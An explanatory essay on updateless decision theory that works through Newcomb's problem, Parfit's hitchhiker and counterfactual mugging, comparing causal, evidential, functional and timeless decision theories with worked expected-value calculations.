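# Updateless decision theory and the argument from exploitability

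## Causal and evidential choice, and what it means to update

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Under most decision theories, an agent (anything with beliefs and aims that has to choose, such as a person, company or program) should revise its beliefs based on what it has observed and then take the act that looks best. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, which is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. It chooses the policy that looks best by the probabilities it held before it observed anything, and carries it out even when its observations make the prescribed act look like a clear loss.

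The usual argument for updateless decision theory is that agents who re-decide after each observation are exploitable. In a small family of cases, most of them involving someone who can predict the agent's choices, such agents foreseeably end up poorer than agents who keep to the best policy. Critics answer that a policy can be worth having and still require an irrational act later. Judging this dispute requires some standard concepts from decision theory. It also requires distinguishing the dispute from an older one between causal and evidential decision theory, which uses similar thought experiments about predictors and boxes of money.

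### Expected utility, priors and posteriors

Decision theorists represent how good an outcome is for an agent by a number, its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing is therefore worth $30 to an agent whose utility is proportional to money. For convenience, utility is proportional to money in all the cases that follow. The standard advice is to choose an option with the highest expected utility.

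The probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, and they ought to change as evidence comes in. The orthodox rule for changing them is conditionalisation. The agent starts with a prior, its probabilities before the observation. On learning some evidence E, and nothing else, it drops every possibility that E rules out to probability zero and scales up the remaining ones by a common factor until they sum to one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the procedure. What results is the posterior. In symbols, the new probability of a hypothesis H is the old probability of H given E:

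P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The following example is adapted from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that founded updateless decision theory. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws two without replacement. Before the first draw, the probability that the second ball will be red is 1/2. Suppose the first ball is red. The prior probability of two reds was 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, and the prior probability of a red first ball was 1/2, so the posterior probability that the second ball is red is (2/9) / (1/2) = 4/9.

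Suppose the agent wins $9 for naming the second ball's colour correctly, and may look at the first ball before it answers. It can look, conditionalise on what it sees, and then compare the available acts. After a red ball, "red" is worth 4/9 × $9 = $4 and "white" is worth $5, so the agent says "white". An agent is updateful if it evaluates each action using the agent's posterior probabilities at the moment of choice.

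The other way is to compare policies before seeing the first ball. There are four, since each of the two observations allows two answers. Under the prior, always saying "red" or always saying "white" is worth $4.50, repeating the first ball's colour is worth $4, and naming the opposite colour is worth $5. An updateless agent chooses the last policy, so it says "white" when it sees a red ball. Both agents make the same bet. They choose differently only in special cases, where what the agent sees or gains depends on what its policy prescribes for some other observation, or on somebody's forecast of that policy.

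### Newcomb's problem with a closed box

The older dispute is about a case in which the agent sees nothing informative before choosing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) states it in what has become the usual form. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, whom later writers often call Omega, has already forecast the agent's choice, filled the boxes and left. She put the million in the closed box if and only if she forecast that the agent would take only that box. Her forecasts of this kind have been right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

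| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action on whose performance one would expect the best outcome. An agent who learned that it had taken only the closed box would be 99% confident of finding the million there. An agent who learned that it had taken both would be 99% confident that the closed box was empty. The expected utilities are then:

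- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

With these payoffs, one-boxers do better on average than two-boxers as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Many readers of *Scientific American* worked out this threshold for themselves when the magazine ran the problem in 1973. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who had brought the problem into print, replied to their letters the following year in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 correspondents, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the others thought the set-up was impossible or inconsistent.

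Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best expected causal effects. Here it recommends two-boxing, which the 37 favored. The million is already either in the closed box or not. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000, and if it is not, taking both yields $1,000 rather than nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either state, so it dominates one-boxing. An expected utility calculation gives the same result. Let q be the agent's probability that the closed box is full. The agent's choice cannot affect the contents, so one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, whatever the value of q.

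Nozick asked his readers to imagine that the far side of the closed box is glass, and that someone has been looking into it for a week. This does not seem to change the decision, yet whatever the onlooker has seen, an agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than it would have got by taking only the closed one. Nozick also pointed out, against several of the letters, that someone who accepts the dominance argument expects to have been predicted correctly and to get only $1,000, but still thinks it best to take both.

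### Two readings of "if I do this"

The two sides agree on the payoffs, the predictor's record, and the fact that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. They disagree only about the probability that the closed box is full *if* the agent takes it alone.

Under EDT, this "if" expresses an ordinary conditional probability, the probability that the box is full given that the agent one-boxes. Under CDT, it concerns what the act would cause. In a 1972 letter, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of a subjunctive conditional, such as "if the agent were to take one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing." Because the act does not cause the forecast, this probability equals the probability that the forecast was one-boxing, whichever act the agent is considering. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978 and used it to distinguish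 the two theories.

The difference is easy to see in the notation of *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), where D is the agent's decision, U is its utility and Obs is what it has observed. An evidential agent maximises E[U | D = d, Obs], the expected utility given its observations and the fact that it does d. A causal agent maximises E[U | do(D = d), Obs], where do(D = d) means that an outside intervention sets the decision to d. The intervention cuts the link between the agent's dispositions and its act, so the act is no longer evidence about the forecast. In principle, a trial that randomly assigned similar agents to one-box or two-box could measure the causal quantity, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignments.

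Choosing between acts by conditional probability works well enough in everyday cases, where dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. He is mistaken because studying makes passing more likely. One might suppose that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem the states are not independent of the acts, which would seem to settle the matter in favor of one-boxing.

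Nozick rejected this position because of cases like the following. A man knows that one of two men was his father. The first died young of a painful inherited disease, and the gene that caused it also produces a leaning towards scholarship. Any son of his would have inherited both. The second man had no such gene. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in baseball, but choosing it would be evidence that the first man was his father and that he will therefore die in his thirties. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should play baseball to make an early death less likely, since his choice is evidence about who his father was but has no influence on it. On the causal view, Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with the forecast in place of the gene.

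Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. The gene presumably works through the son's inclinations. If he can tell by introspection that he is drawn to scholarship, he already has the evidence, and his choice adds nothing to it. Ellery Eells argued along these lines that EDT gives the sensible answer in such cases without appealing to causation. But the argument also applies to Newcomb's problem, where it implies that an evidential agent should take both boxes, so it is of little use to anyone defending one-boxing. It also requires agents who know their own beliefs and desires rather well, and critics such as David Lewis objected that a theory of rational choice should cover agents who do not.

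Causal decision theory also faces an objection, since one-boxers reliably leave with more money. Its defenders usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Nozick, who favoured two boxes, did not claim that his parallel cases proved him right. He warned that whatever makes one case clear and another difficult may also be a reason to decide them differently.

### Whether to update is a separate question

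Conditionalisation plays no role in these calculations. Before choosing, the agent sees a closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000, which would be there whatever the predictor had forecast. Nothing it observes depends on the forecast, so its posterior about the closed box equals its prior. Removing the observation from either formula therefore changes none of the numbers. EDT still assigns $990,000 to taking only the closed box and $11,000 to taking both, and CDT still finds a $1,000 advantage for taking both. If the second box is also transparent, what the agent sees does depend on the forecast, and conditionalisation then matters.

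So there are two questions to put to a decision theory. One is how it connects acts with outcomes, by conditional probability or by causal influence. The other is whether it evaluates acts after conditioning on what the agent has observed, or evaluates policies by the prior. MacDermott and colleagues use the two questions as the axes of a classification. The updateless forms replace the decision D with the rule that produces it, which in a problem with a single choice is the agent's policy, and they leave the observations out. For the closed box the verdicts are these:

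| | Updateful | Updateless |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | one box |
| Causal | both boxes | one box |

In the bottom row, the updateless causal agent chooses differently from the updateful one, even though the closed-box problem does not depend on updating. This is because going updateless, as MacDermott and colleagues define it, involves two changes. The agent stops conditioning on its observations, which makes no difference here, and it evaluates its whole policy instead of a single act, which changes its choice. An accurate forecast depends on what sort of chooser the agent is, so the agent's policy causally influences both the predictor's forecast and the agent's own act. Intervening on the policy therefore changes the probable contents of the box, and the causal calculation now gives one-boxing an expected $990,000.

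An updateless causal theorist still differs from an evidential one. However early the son adopts a policy of playing baseball, it does not change who his father was, so an updateless causal agent in his position still becomes an academic. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar contrast by supposing that someone offers a causal agent binding commitments in advance. The agent would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast, but would see no point in committing to give up smoking in an imaginary world where smoking is only a symptom of whatever causes cancer.

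The two updateless theories also differ in a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Each agent gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. MacDermott and colleagues find that updateless EDT cooperates, because an agent's own policy is evidence about its twin's. Updateless CDT defects, because physically changing one copy's policy doesn't change the other's. Functional decision theory, a later rival, treats the two copies as running one procedure and cooperates. Deciding whether to update therefore doesn't settle whether to choose causally or evidentially, and people who favour updatelessness disagree about the second question. According to the article on updateless decision theory on the discussion forum LessWrong, Dai's formulation leans towards EDT, whereas timeless decision theory, a close relative from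 the same period and the forerunner of functional decision theory, was inspired by CDT.

The cases in this literature come from several authors. William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the two-box puzzle, which reached Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contributed the driver stranded in the desert, who needs a stranger to believe his promise of a later reward. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) anticipated much of the later work, and Yudkowsky and Soares list it among the forerunners of their own theory. The remaining pieces appeared on LessWrong in 2009. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* to 19 March and Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* to 13 August. Dai's post, which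 predates the name "updateless", framed the problem as designing an AI's decision algorithm and remarked almost in passing that the algorithm never explicitly performs a Bayesian update.

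## Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

An agent facing the closed box in Newcomb's problem chooses without knowing the forecast. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent who has reached town knows the driver forecast that it would pay, because the driver would otherwise have left it in the desert. That knowledge is enough to make evidential agents lose, as causal agents do.

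### The driver in the desert

In Parfit's original story, a man's car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. The man offers a large reward for a lift home, but he cannot pay until he gets there, and a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. If he always does what is best for himself, he will have no reason to pay once he is home. He knows this, so he cannot sincerely promise the reward, and the stranger has no reason to help him. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, but not that paying would be rational.

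The story needs some assumptions, which the philosopher Preston Greene spells out in *Rationality and Success* (2013). The man must care only about getting home and spending as little as possible, not about keeping promises or rewarding people who help him. He must be unable to bind himself beforehand, for instance with a drug or a device. The stranger must be unable to make refusing to pay cost the man as much as the reward would. If the stranger could easily sue, paying would be the cheaper option and there would be no puzzle.

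Later discussions mostly use a version from Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is very good at reading facial expressions, and both parties are perfectly selfish. Ekman will take the agent to town only if he profits by it, and he asks whether the agent will give him $100 from a cash machine when they arrive. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, raises the fare to $1,000 and lets the driver ask further questions, such as whether the agent has really thought through what it will do, or is trying to think one thing now while knowing it will think another in the city. Because the driver can ask this, becoming sincere only temporarily won't help the agent get a ride.

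The agent's face matters only as evidence of what the agent will do. Greene defends this point against earlier writers who located the problem in something else that other people could detect: Parfit in the man's beliefs, David Gauthier in his dispositions and John Broome in his intentions. If the driver sees that the man believes he will pay, but expects him to change his mind once he is home, the belief does not help the man. A man who believes he will refuse may still get a lift if the driver expects him to relent. The case requires the driver to predict the later act reliably, which makes the driver a predictor in the same sense as Omega.

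Greene finds the same structure in an example that Gauthier adapted from David Hume. Two farmers would both do better by harvesting together, but one crop ripens a week before the other, and the farmer who gets help first has no selfish reason to return it. In Broome's example, a shepherd would like to get safe passage from a wolf by handing over his juiciest lamb once the flock is safe. In each case, one party will provide a large benefit only if they predict that the recipient will make a small sacrifice afterwards.

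### Why causal and evidential agents refuse

Suppose that surviving is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, dying is worth $0, and the fare is $1,000. Once in town, the agent ends up with $999,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses.

Once in town, a causal agent reasons that nothing it does can put it back in the desert. The only relevant effect of paying would be to lose $1,000, so it refuses.

An evidential agent also refuses to pay, even though it takes one box in Newcomb's problem with a closed box. In the desert, learning that it was going to pay would be excellent news, because drivers rescue people who are going to pay. But in town the agent already knows that the driver rescued it, so learning that it had paid would tell it only that it was $1,000 poorer.

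Both agents can work this out in advance, while the driver is watching them. Neither can honestly say that it will pay, so the driver leaves both to die. Both see the value of being someone who pays, and in the desert either would gladly take a pill that forced it to hand over the money later. They fail because they lack dynamic consistency, the property of still preferring, when the time comes, the act one planned as best beforehand.

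### When the driver makes mistakes

The argument does not need a perfect driver. Let p be the probability that the driver correctly forecasts what the agent would do in town, and suppose it is the same for agents who would pay and agents who would refuse. An agent whose policy is to pay gets its lift when the driver reads it correctly. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets one only when the driver misreads it. The two policies are therefore worth

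- paying: p × $999,000
- refusing: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Paying is the better policy when 999,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p), or when the prediction accuracy p exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, about 50.03%. At the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, paying has an expected value of $989,010, compared with $10,000 for refusing.

The driver may also be better at spotting one kind of agent than the other. Suppose the driver rescues payers with probability a and refusers with probability b. Paying is then the better policy when 999,000a > 1,000,000b, that is, when the driver rescues refusers less than 99.9% as often as payers. Arbital makes the same point informally, noting that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces still poses the problem, provided the change in the chance of survival is worth more than the fare.

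Allowing for mistakes also makes the conflict between the two ways of choosing easier to see. Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each meet a driver who is right 99% of the time. On average, 990 payers and 10 refusers reach town, while 10 payers and 990 refusers die in the desert. Each refuser in town is $1,000 better off than each payer there, and a payer who looked only at its options in town would see that it could have kept the money. Comparing policies by the prior takes the deaths into account, but an agent that compares acts after conditioning on being in town has already excluded them.

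### The same problem with boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see what is in each of two boxes. One always holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind.

A causal agent takes both boxes, as it did when the large box was closed. An evidential agent now does the same, because its choice is no longer evidence about contents it can see. If either agent sees that the large box is full, taking both is worth $1,001,000 and leaving the $1,000 behind is worth $1,000,000. But the predictor can anticipate this, so such agents will nearly always find the large box empty, and an evidential agent would pay not to see the contents before choosing.

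In the hitchhiker and in transparent Newcomb alike, someone grants a large benefit on a forecast that the agent will then give up $1,000. The outcomes line up as follows:

| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the benefit and gives up $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gets the benefit and keeps $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Does not get the benefit | $0 | $1,000 |

Each figure in the right-hand column is $1,000 higher than its neighbour, because an agent who finds the large box empty can still take the $1,000 from the small one. This guaranteed sum cannot affect which policy is better. With a predictor of accuracy p, the policies are worth

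- leaving the $1,000 when the large box is full: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000
- taking both boxes when the large box is full: (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000

Subtracting $1,000 from each expected total leaves p × $999,000 for a one-boxer and (1 − p) × $1,000,000 for a two-boxer. These are the same values as in the hitchhiker case, so the threshold is again about 50.03%. At 99% accuracy, the full totals are $990,010 and $11,000. The threshold for the closed box was slightly higher, 50.05%, because a one-boxer gets nothing in that version if the predictor misjudges them.

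Greene reaches the same equivalence starting instead from the hitchhiker, the farmers and the shepherd, and concludes that they are all Newcomb problems in which somebody has opened the box with the million. Gibbard and Harper had already described such a variant, in which the subject takes the contents of the closed box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. They used it to defend causal decision theory against the objection that one-boxers end up richer, since in this variant evidential agents end up poor too.

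The equivalence depends on what the predictor forecasts. Suppose she fills the large box whenever she expects the agent to take only one box, without specifying what the agent sees. An agent could then make any forecast wrong by taking one box when the large one is empty and both when it is full. Christopher Meacham avoided this problem by excluding such policies. MacDermott and colleagues have the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to seeing a full box. That forecast depends on the agent's policy, and no policy can contradict it.

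Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent problem to Drescher's *Good and Real*. According to Yudkowsky's 2009 post, Drescher's version was more demanding, because the predictor fills the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 whether that box looks full or empty. She is also wrong 1% of the time. The best policy is still to leave the $1,000 in both cases, for an expected $990,000, but one in a hundred agents who follow it will find the large box empty and get nothing. In a matching hitchhiker case, the hitchhiker would have to give up $1,000 even if the driver had abandoned them, so this version does not parallel Parfit's case.

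### Why the two cases strike people differently

Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay the driver but that someone looking at two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares offer two explanations for the difference. One is that the vivid detail is the money in the box problem and the prospect of dying in the desert. The other is that the hitchhiker's choice has moral overtones, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who has just saved the hitchhiker's life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

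This seems right, but it doesn't favor either verdict. The equivalence shows that a purely selfish agent should pay in the desert case if and only if it should leave the $1,000 in the box case, but not whether it should do both or neither. Greene's assumptions exclude gratitude and promise-keeping from the hitchhiker's aims. If those aims are what make paying seem obviously correct, then the intuition doesn't apply to Greene's hitchhiker, and a causal theorist can reasonably say that a purely selfish agent in town should keep the money.

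The driver's motives may also make a difference. Arbital points out that he acts for understandable reasons, whereas Omega runs strange experiments for no apparent purpose. It is harder to dismiss the driver than Omega as someone who has decided to reward irrational people, because the driver only wants his fare and declines to carry people who won't pay it.

### How functional decision theory pays

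Functional decision theory (FDT) leads to paying in both problems. The theory rests on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, which holds between two outputs that depend on the same function. They illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who reads 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows the same, and it makes little sense to imagine their answers differing unless one has malfunctioned. A coincidental similarity does not involve this dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

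On this view, a predictor who models the agent well is like the second calculator. LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* applies this idea to the desert encounter. While talking to the driver, the agent uses a model of its own future decision procedure to foresee what it will do in town, and the driver reads the result in the agent's face. The agent's action in town and its earlier prediction of that action are outputs of the same procedure, so the agent cannot sensibly imagine changing one without the other.

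The rule is to choose the action a that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's probabilities, and x is what it has observed. G is a graph of dependencies, including which events depend on the output of the agent's own procedure. A causal agent intervenes on its physical act and conditions on x. A functional agent intervenes on the output that its procedure gives for the input x, and does not condition on x. A new observation therefore changes which output the functional agent intervenes on, but does not remove any possibilities from its calculation.

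For the hitchhiker, x is the observation of being in town. If the procedure's output for that input were "pay", a 99% accurate driver would very probably have rescued the agent, and the expected value is $989,010. If the output were "refuse", the driver would very probably have driven off, and the expected value is $10,000. The agent therefore pays, even though it is already in town when it makes this calculation.

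Yudkowsky and Soares work through the transparent boxes with an agent called Fiona, who sees that the large box is full. Let q be her probability that she would take both boxes if the large one were empty. Her expected payoff is then $990,000 + $10q for leaving the $1,000 and $10,010 + $990q for taking both boxes, so leaving the $1,000 is better by more than $979,000 for any q. One displayed formula in their example includes Fiona's observation of the full box, but the calculation that follows also counts the cases in which the box is empty, as their general rule requires. If she had conditioned on the full box, she would have taken both boxes.

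Fiona can see the million, yet when she considers taking both boxes she imagines a situation in which it is probably not there. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is odd. Fiona is following the reasoning her procedure prescribes for a full box. If that reasoning ended in taking both, the predictor would very probably have foreseen it and shown her an empty box, and she would never have acted on it. This requires no signal travelling back in time. Critics are unpersuaded. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), counts Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes among the cases in which the theory gives "insane recommendations".

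Functional decision theory also lacks a method for finding out what depends on a procedure's output, whereas causal theorists can explain how experiments reveal which events cause which. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. It matters little in the hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb problems, because there the forecast follows the agent's policy by stipulation.

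### Can a timeless agent pay without being updateless?

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, presents FDT's forerunner, timeless decision theory (TDT), as an extension of causal networks which represents the agent as a computational process that may be correlated with other processes. His earlier post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gives the rule. The agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of the computation it implements, wherever that computation runs. In symbols, it chooses the action A that maximises

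Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and "□→" stands for "if this were so, that would be so".

Yudkowsky's 2009 posts both list Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that timeless decision theory solves. The theory does not seem to be updateless, since one of the posts describes a case in which the agent has already learned how a coin fell, and Yudkowsky admits that he has no general theory that gives the answer he wants there. So an agent apparently doesn't have to be updateless to pay the driver, and Arbital states this explicitly. A timeless agent, "even without the updateless feature", will pay because it reasons in town that if its algorithm had yielded "refuse", it would have died in the desert.

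Whether this is correct depends on whether the agent still takes it as given that it is in town when it imagines refusing. If it does, it considers only cases in which the driver picked it up. Even an agent whose computation yields "refuse" has such cases, because a 99% accurate driver misreads it 1% of the time. Refusing is worth $1,000,000 in those cases, whereas paying is worth $999,000 in the cases where the computation yields "pay". So the agent refuses, even though it is choosing the logical output of a computation rather than a physical act.

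If the driver makes even one mistake in a trillion predictions, then for an agent already in town, the expected value of refusing to pay is $1,000 higher than that of paying. If the driver is perfect, no agent who would refuse ever reaches town, so the expected value of refusing, given that the agent is in town, is undefined. Readers may then miss the result because they mistakenly use the value of dying in the desert instead.

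This is essentially how MacDermott and colleagues analyse FDT, which they treat as updatelessness combined with a logical notion of causal dependence, on which changing an agent's policy also changes that of anything running the same code. To separate the two features, they construct an updateful version of FDT, which as far as they know nobody had proposed before, and compare it with an updateless version of CDT:

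| | Transparent boxes, both full | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | take both | defect |
| Updateless CDT | leave the $1,000 | defect |
| Updateful FDT | take both | cooperate |
| FDT | leave the $1,000 | cooperate |

The results for the boxes depend only on whether the agent updates, while the kind of dependence it recognises is all that matters for the twins. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the transparent boxes, so the same analysis applies. An updateless causal agent pays the driver because its policy is an ordinary cause of the forecast, as it was with the closed box, and this requires no appeal to logical dependence. Choosing a policy is not enough by itself, however, since MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent who compares whole policies while still conditioning on its observation will generally choose as it would by comparing acts.

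But another reading of the timeless rule fits Arbital's wording better. The agent can use its observation to revise its beliefs about background facts, such as whether the driver read it correctly. It then supposes that its computation yields "refuse" and recalculates everything that depends on that output, including its rescue. This is a standard way of evaluating a counterfactual on a causal graph. If the agent initially thought itself equally likely to pay or refuse, it is still 99% confident after arriving in town that the driver read it correctly. Paying then has an expected value of $989,010 and refusing has one of $10,000, so it pays.

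Even on this reading, updating can make the agent choose badly. Suppose it had been 99% sure that it would refuse. Before the rescue, the probability that it would pay and the driver would read it correctly was 0.01 × 0.99. The probability that it would refuse and the driver would misread it was 0.99 × 0.01. These are equal, so after arriving the agent is only 50% confident that the driver read it correctly. Paying now has an expected value of $499,500 and refusing has one of $500,000, so the agent refuses, as it expected to. An updateless agent keeps using its prior 99% confidence in the driver, so it pays regardless of what it had expected to do.

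So Arbital's claim is defensible, but only if the agent stops treating its rescue as settled when it evaluates refusing to pay. That is a large part of what MacDermott and colleagues mean by updatelessness. Yudkowsky's formula does not settle whether a timeless agent does this, because it does not specify whether the "rest of universe" includes the fact that the driver picked the agent up. In the 2010 LessWrong discussion *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, one commenter called the theory underspecified for such cases. On the more generous reading, a timeless agent can reconsider its rescue because the rescue depended on what its computation would yield. It has no comparable reason to keep counting the other side of a coin it has already seen, because how the coin fell did not depend on its computation.

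## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a benefit in a world that did not happen

The hitchhiker who reaches town was rescued because the driver predicted that it would pay. In counterfactual mugging, a case Vladimir Nesov published in 2009, the agent has received nothing. A coin toss that its choices did not affect has gone against it, and a predictor asks it for money because she would have given it a reward if the coin had fallen the other way.

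### The offer

Omega, whom the agent knows to be honest and a perfect predictor, tells the agent that she has tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, she would have given the agent $10,000, but only if she had predicted that the agent would pay her $100 on tails. It landed tails, so she asks for the $100.

The post *Counterfactual Mugging* adds conditions that rule out the easy reasons for paying. The agent's choice has no other effects. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it cannot hope to do better next time. It first heard of the game when Omega told it the result, so it had no chance to commit to paying beforehand. Nesov also makes the coin deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin lands both ways in different branches, and an agent that cared about its counterparts might think $100 a fair price for their $10,000. A deterministic coin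 lands the same way in nearly every branch, so there are almost no counterparts to benefit.

Drescher had described a similar case in *Good and Real*. In his version, the predictor runs two simulations instead of one, and the agent has to deduce how the coin fell. He thought Nesov's version made the point more clearly. Drescher and Nesov both argue that the agent should decide by the coin's original probabilities even though it knows the result.

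Those probabilities describe the agent's uncertainty, so the coin need not be random in any deeper sense. A commenter on Nesov's post points out that Omega might not have tossed it yet. She could foresee that a coin will land tails in a thousand years and ask for the $100 today. But she must have settled the terms without using her knowledge of the result. If she offered the deal only for coins that she knew would land tails, agents who paid would lose $100 every time.

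### What paying is worth in advance

Since the agent has nothing to decide on heads, the only policies to compare are paying on tails and refusing on tails. With a perfect predictor, they give these results:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing.

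Omega can make mistakes, as the driver could. If she predicts payers and refusers alike correctly with probability p, the policies are worth

- paying: 0.5 × p × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100
- refusing: 0.5 × (1 − p) × $10,000

Paying is better when 10,000p − 100 > 10,000(1 − p), which means p must exceed 50.5%. At 99% accuracy, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50. If Omega recognises payers and refusers with different accuracy, paying is better whenever a payer's chance of the reward on heads is more than one percentage point higher than a refuser's.

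The coin does not have to be fair either. With a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy as long as the prior probability of tails is below 10,000/10,100, or about 99%.

### Why this is harder than the hitchhiker

If the driver predicts perfectly, the hitchhiker's policy of paying always does better than refusing. In counterfactual mugging, paying does better if the coin lands heads and worse if it lands tails, so anyone who recommends it has to weigh the two results against each other. The weight of one half on heads is the agent's probability from before it learned that the coin had landed tails. If the agent uses its current probabilities, heads has a weight of zero and refusing is the better policy.

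LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging calls the hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem "all-upside" cases, because being updateless improves the agent's own situation. It calls counterfactual mugging a "mixed-upside" case, because the benefit goes to other possible versions of the agent.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who predicts perfectly brings only payers to town, so everyone who faces the choice to pay the fare is better off than any refuser. If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers play Omega's game, however, the coin lands tails for about 500 of each, and those payers end up $100 poorer than those refusers. The other payers receive Omega's large reward, but none of it goes to the payers who lost $100.

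One reader of Nesov's post tried to make paying more intuitive by replacing Omega with a neighbour. A company is selling lottery tickets door to door at $100 each for a prize of $10,000. When it reaches your house, only two tickets are left and none of the others has won. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one of the two for you, and it loses. Several readers agreed that you owe Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is a friend, and repaying him preserves the friendship and encourages him to do similar favours. He also didn't make the winnings depend on whether you would have repaid him after a loss. These differences may explain the intuition, so the story gives little support to paying Omega, a stranger who never bought anything for you.

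### Before the toss and after it

After the toss, a causal agent refuses. Paying cannot make the coin land heads, and its only effect is to lose $100.

An evidential agent also refuses to pay, for the same reason as in the hitchhiker case. Paying would be evidence that Omega would have rewarded it on heads, but the agent already knows the coin landed tails.

Before the toss, evidential and causal agents would both prefer to be the kind that pays. An evidential agent that learned it would pay on tails would expect to gain $4,950. A causal agent would want to commit to paying if it could do so before Omega made her prediction, because the commitment would then cause her to predict payment. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses. Refusing on tails then costs $1,000 and paying costs $100, so even an updateful agent pays. If the agent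 had no other way to commit itself, it would give up to $4,950 for the contract.

LessWrong's entry reports general agreement that an agent should commit itself if it can, and disagreement about what it should do if it has not. Schwarz makes the same distinction in Newcomb's problem. He thinks it is uncontroversial that someone who can bind themselves to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, but binding turns the future self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides on the basis of its information and goals at the time. In Nesov's case nobody has bound the agent, so the question of what it should decide remains. An updateless agent pays even without a contract, because it still compares the two policies at even odds.

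### A predictor who rewards refusers

If Omega can reward agents who would pay, another predictor could reward agents who would refuse. A commenter under Nesov's post called this predictor No-mega. Without asking for anything, No-mega predicts whether an agent would have paid Omega $100 if asked, and gives $10,000 to any agent who would have refused.

Suppose that exactly one of the two will appear, No-mega with probability q and Omega with probability 1 − q, and that both predict perfectly. The agent's policies are now worth

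- paying Omega on tails: (1 − q) × $4,950
- refusing Omega on tails: q × $10,000

Paying is better when q is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. If the two predictors are equally likely, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000, so an updateless agent should refuse. Another commenter got a threshold of 9/29, or about 0.31, for a version in which the fee was a tenth of the prize. With a negligible fee, the threshold would rise only to a third, because Omega rewards payers only on heads, while No-mega rewards refusers however the coin lands.

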